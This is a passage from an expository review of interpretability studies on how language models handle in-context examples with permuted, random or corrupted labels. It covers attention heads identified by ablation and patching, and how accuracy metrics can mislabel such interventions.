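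Halawi and colleagues chose the five highest-scoring heads using a toy task, sorting objects into plants, sports and animals, and tested them on the 14 real datasets. Setting these heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about a point. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the five heads also raised the logit of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label, while for random sets of heads the difference averaged about zero. The researchers call the five heads "false induction heads".

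Removing all the late heads closes about 40% of GPT-J's gap, based on the averages in the table, so five heads account for a similar share. The researchers suggest that the rest of the gap may come from components they didn't identify, or that zeroing the heads may have done some damage.

The word "false" describes the prompt better than the heads, because a head that copies the labels of similar examples will copy correct labels as readily as wrong ones. Copying permuted labels amounts to following the permutation, while copying random labels repeats noise. The heads also spread errors that follow no rule, since removing the same five heads closed 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for the half-correct mix, while removing random heads widened both gaps.

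*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar sequence in newer small models when all eight examples have the same label. In one task, the model had to choose "dog" or "cat" for a short description. When every example was labelled "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered "dog" for at most 12% of the descriptions of dogs. A logit lens on Llama-3.2-1B gave "dog" the higher score for nearly all descriptions of dogs in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14.

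Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. However, the accuracy measure used only descriptions of dogs, so a general bias towards "dog" in the middle layers would also produce a score near 100%. The median correction that Halawi and colleagues used guards against this. Also, with balanced labels, accuracy fell from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, which is hard to explain if the middle layers reliably held the answer.

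Liu's causal results are also mixed. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a correctly labelled prompt restored 98.4% of the lost probability of "dog". But that prompt ended in the same query, so the patch may have copied the answer instead of the task. Zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" didn't reduce the errors, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

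### One wrong example among several

Models can often do ordinary classification tasks without any examples, so their errors on such tasks may reflect a conflict between the labels and what they already know. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* uses two tasks that depend on the examples. In one, the model has to work out which operation a question mark stands for, as in this prompt of the same kind:

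```
4 ? 3 = 7
5 ? 3 = 15
7 ? 1 = 8
6 ? 5 = 11
9 ? 3 =
```

Three examples fit addition, which gives 12. The second fits multiplication, which gives 27. In the other task, the model learns the meanings of invented words from phrases that contain them.

Without examples, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored 32–42% on the operator task, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three operations. They scored 3–8% on the invented-word task. With four correct examples, they scored 82–99% across the two tasks.

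The researchers then corrupted one example in prompts containing four, six or eight. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the operator task, even though correct examples outnumbered the wrong one by up to seven to one. The Bayesian reader described earlier, who expects 5% of labels to be wrong, would favour the majority rule by 361 to 1 (19²) with four examples and by about 47 million to 1 (19⁶) with eight.

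The damage from a wrong example depended on its position in the prompt, although position carries no information about the rule. Liu found an extreme case with uniform labels, where one correctly labelled example just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

Most of the new errors on the operator task followed the corrupted example. Among the answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B matched the result of the corrupted operation. A random choice between the two wrong operations would have produced about 50%. The models were therefore applying a rule shown once instead of the one shown several times.

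Probes could detect both rules at once, but this is weaker evidence of a competition between the rules than it seems. The researchers trained each probe to detect whether a rule appeared anywhere in the examples, even in only one of the four, so it should respond to a single corrupted example even if the model has already discounted that example.

The logit lens showed both rules gaining probability in late layers. In the published example, one corrupted line lowered the correct rule's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 near the end of the network and raised the corrupted rule's from zero to 0.22, so the correct rule remained more likely. These readouts may not show how the errors arose, because the researchers had changed the prompt to ask directly for the name of the operation, while in the accuracy tests the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering.

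The researchers selected two groups of individual heads to test. "Vulnerability heads" attend strongly to an example and change their output a lot when it is corrupted. "Susceptible heads" are those whose direct support for the correct rule drops most. The table shows the relative percentage change in accuracy on corrupted operator prompts after removing 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind.

| Model | Vulnerability heads removed | Susceptible heads removed | Random heads removed |
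|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6 to +8.5 | +8.2 to +10.3 | −4.7 to −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +1.9 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 to +11.1 | +0.9 to +4.3 | −4.4 to −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 to +4.6 | +1.3 to +2.0 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

Removing the selected heads always gave higher accuracy than removing random ones, but the gain exceeded 10% in only two of the 24 combinations. In Qwen3-4B, it never reached 2%, with a reported uncertainty of nearly one percentage point. These gains are relative, so a 2% gain on an accuracy of 60% would be only 1.2 points. Qwen3-4B also had the highest reported share of errors that followed the corrupted rule, so the selected heads account for little of this behaviour in the model that showed it most clearly.

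The researchers chose not to use activation patching to find the susceptible heads. They argue that patching clean activations into an early head removes the conflict before it reaches later heads, which would make the early head appear to resolve it. This is a fair criticism of ordinary patching, but their alternative measures only what a head writes directly to the output. It misses any effect the head has through later heads, which path patching would detect.

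### When the wrong labels form a rule

One wrong example in eight is hard to see as anything but a mistake, especially when the prompt refers to a single operator. But forty labels that all follow the same permutation define a task, and a model that follows them may have inferred that task correctly.

Suppose a reader initially puts the odds at a million to one against the labels "positive" and "negative" having been swapped. With the same 5% error rate, five swapped examples multiply the odds in favour of a swap by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. After 40 such examples, the reader should give the swapped label almost every time. By this standard, GPT-J should have followed the permuted labels more consistently.

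Whether the reader should follow the swapped labels also depends on what the answer is for. Someone who has written 40 swapped labels will probably swap the next one too, so the swapped label is the best prediction of how the text continues. But a user who swapped the labels by accident and wants to know whether a review is favourable needs the correct label.

This objection applies to some of the results more than others. Random labels and half-correct labels in two-class tasks contain no rule worth following, yet they also lowered GPT-J's accuracy. Some of Halawi and colleagues' prompts also included an instruction, such as to decide whether two questions were equivalent, and following the permuted labels meant going against that instruction. Uniform labels fit a very simple rule, "always answer 'cat'", and Liu accepts that they are strong evidence for a task with a constant output.

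To test whether their models were simply learning a new labelling, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews. They reasoned that if the meaning of the labels didn't matter, the layer-by-layer readouts should look the same with either pair. But stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the ordinary label words, not with the letters.

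This shows that the early readouts depend on what the label words ordinarily mean. A model could still relabel in its later layers, by first arriving at "positive" and then applying the rule that good reviews are labelled "negative". With the labels "A" and "B", the lens could detect no ordinary answer in the first stage.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced a two-step process of this kind in arithmetic. Their prompts contained examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", which are all wrong in ordinary arithmetic but fit the rule "add the numbers, then add one". A model that follows the examples completes "3+3=" with 7 instead of the ordinary answer, 6.

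All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, gave more off-by-one answers as the number of examples grew. With eight examples, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 gave the off-by-one answer almost every time. The answer to the query never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't have copied it.

To find the components responsible in Gemma-2 9B, the researchers paired each off-by-one prompt with one that had the same sums with ordinary answers. They path-patched from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run and measured how far each patch moved the model back towards answering 6.

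This search led to three groups of heads:

- Previous-token heads act at each example's answer and attend to the equals sign before it. Ye and colleagues propose that they record the mismatch between the sum the model expected there and the answer it then read.
- Function-induction heads act at the last equals sign. They attend to the answers in the examples and pass on the "+1".
- Consolidation heads act in the last two layers, and their role is less clear.

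The arrangement resembles an ordinary induction head and its partner in an earlier layer, except that it carries an operation instead of a particular token. No single head seems to carry the whole "+1". When the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", one head raised the score of the next number, another raised all larger digits, and others lowered the score of the original number or the one before it, so that together they favoured the number plus one.

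The evidence that the model needs these heads is strong. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs with zeros or averages had the same result, while replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

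However, the three groups of heads don't fully explain the behaviour. The logit of the ordinary answer minus that of the off-by-one answer averaged 7.17 with ordinary examples and −1.26 with off-by-one examples. When only the identified heads carried the off-by-one information, the difference was 0.56. Ye and colleagues describe this as recovering 78.4% of the effect, but the difference was still positive, so the model still favoured the ordinary answer, 6. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, just enough for the model to favour the off-by-one answer, 7.

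Ye and colleagues interpret the permuted-label results in the same way. The final answer is f(g(x)), where g is the ordinary task and f is the change that the examples demonstrate. For permuted labels, g classifies the text and f swaps the label. For off-by-one addition, g adds the numbers and f adds one. On this reading, accuracy against the ordinary labels falls in late layers because the model is applying f. The theory fits both sets of results, but the researchers didn't test whether the false induction heads in GPT-J work like the function-induction heads in Gemma.

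### What else depends on these heads?

Removing the six heads from Gemma also harmed its performance on other tasks that require adjusting a familiar answer. In one, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the usual correct one. In another, it had to replace each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Accuracy fell substantially, to 12% on one set of multiple-choice questions and 36% on the letter task. When the researchers also removed three weaker heads, accuracy fell to about zero on both.

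Base-8 addition is a useful case because its examples can look like mistakes. In base 8, 25 + 16 = 43, whereas in base 10 the sum is 41. The sum 60 + 16 = 76 is correct in both bases, so that example is ambiguous. The table shows how many of 100 answers were correct for each kind of sum after 32 examples.

| Kind of sum | Example | Correct answers, intact model | Correct answers without the six heads |
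|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both systems | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 | 100 |
| Only the last digit differs | 25 + 16 = 43 | 14 | 0 |
| Both digits differ | 13 + 35 = 50 | 16 | 0 |

Gemma was already poor at base-8 addition, but without the six heads it did ordinary addition every time. It improved on the first kind of sum because it no longer made unnecessary adjustments. Testing only those sums would have suggested that removing the heads was harmless.

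Ye and colleagues warn that removing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could similarly damage useful abilities. Their experiments don't show that this would happen in GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues checked the effect of removing the heads on correctly labelled prompts, but not on tasks in which an unusual labelling was intended.

### Scoring the answers without choosing a rule

It is often impossible to tell from the prompt alone whether "25 + 16 = 43" is an error or an example of base-8 addition. A researcher who reports "restored accuracy" has assumed it is an error. For example, removing the six function-induction heads on off-by-one prompts raised ordinary addition to 100% and lowered off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%. The same outputs show a complete correction if the examples are mistakes, but a complete loss of the model's ability to do the task if they are instructions.

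A researcher can avoid this choice by separately reporting the share of answers that follow the original intended rule, the share that follow the rule shown by the wrong labels, and the share that follow neither. The figures below are invented examples for a three-way topic classification task with permuted labels.

| Condition | Intended rule | Shown rule | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 20% | 70% | 10% |
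| After removing heads A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After removing heads B | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Both removals raise accuracy under the intended rule. Removing heads A shifts answers from the shown rule to the intended one, whereas removing heads B leaves the model guessing. With only two labels, there may be no separate category for answers that fit neither rule, which would reveal the guessing. A damaged model could rise from 20% to 50% accuracy just by guessing, and the researcher might report the 30-point gain as a recovery.

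As in the tests described earlier, the queries must be ones on which the two rules disagree. Some studies already count answers by type. Halawi and colleagues counted permuted answers separately in the intact model, and Ye and colleagues counted ordinary, off-by-one and other answers for different numbers of examples. The study of conflicting demonstrations classified the new errors but reported only overall accuracy after removing heads. We therefore can't tell whether the accuracy gains came from fewer answers under the corrupted rule or from fewer errors of other kinds.

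Accuracy on correctly labelled prompts is a common check for general damage, but it can miss a loss of the ability to learn from the examples. When the labels are correct, the examples and the ordinary meaning of the label words support the same answer, so a model that stopped learning from the examples could still answer correctly from what it already knew.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separate these two influences. They write each prompt twice, once with natural label words such as "animal" and "food" and once with the words exchanged. In both versions they measure a margin M, the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. Then

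R = (M_natural + M_exchanged) / 2

P = (M_natural − M_exchanged) / 2.

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The table gives averages in nats for base Qwen3 models, with 12 examples per prompt.

| Model size | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R (examples) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
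| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The influence of word meaning grows with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster, so larger models follow swapped labels more strongly. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4B model, both influences were about two and a half times as large and still nearly equal, at 7.30 for R and 6.75 for P.

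Gao and Gao also removed heads one at a time and looked for those whose removal increased P, which implies that these heads normally reduce the influence of word meaning. The sum of their effects rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the margin for exchanged labels rose with it. The heads are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the comparison covers only four models, and adding up single-head effects doesn't show what removing all the heads together would do.

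An intervention can restore accuracy on the ordinary labels while weakening the influence of the examples. Suppose an intervention on the 4B model halves R, the influence of the examples, from 2.87 to about 1.44 and leaves P at 2.52. The margin for natural labels falls from 5.40 to 3.96, so the model still answers these prompts correctly. The margin for exchanged labels falls from 0.35 to −1.08, so the model now gives the ordinary answer, which counts as a correction when scored against the ordinary labels.

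R and P don't replace the three shares, because they compare only two labels and ignore every other possible output. But similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate for GPT-J, where removing the late heads cut the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels from 28.1 to 16.9 points, so the labels had about 40% less influence on accuracy. Average accuracy over the two kinds of prompt rose from 51.5% to 56.0%, which suggests that the model relied more on ordinary meaning rather than simply guessing more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the person who permuted the labels wanted the model to follow them.
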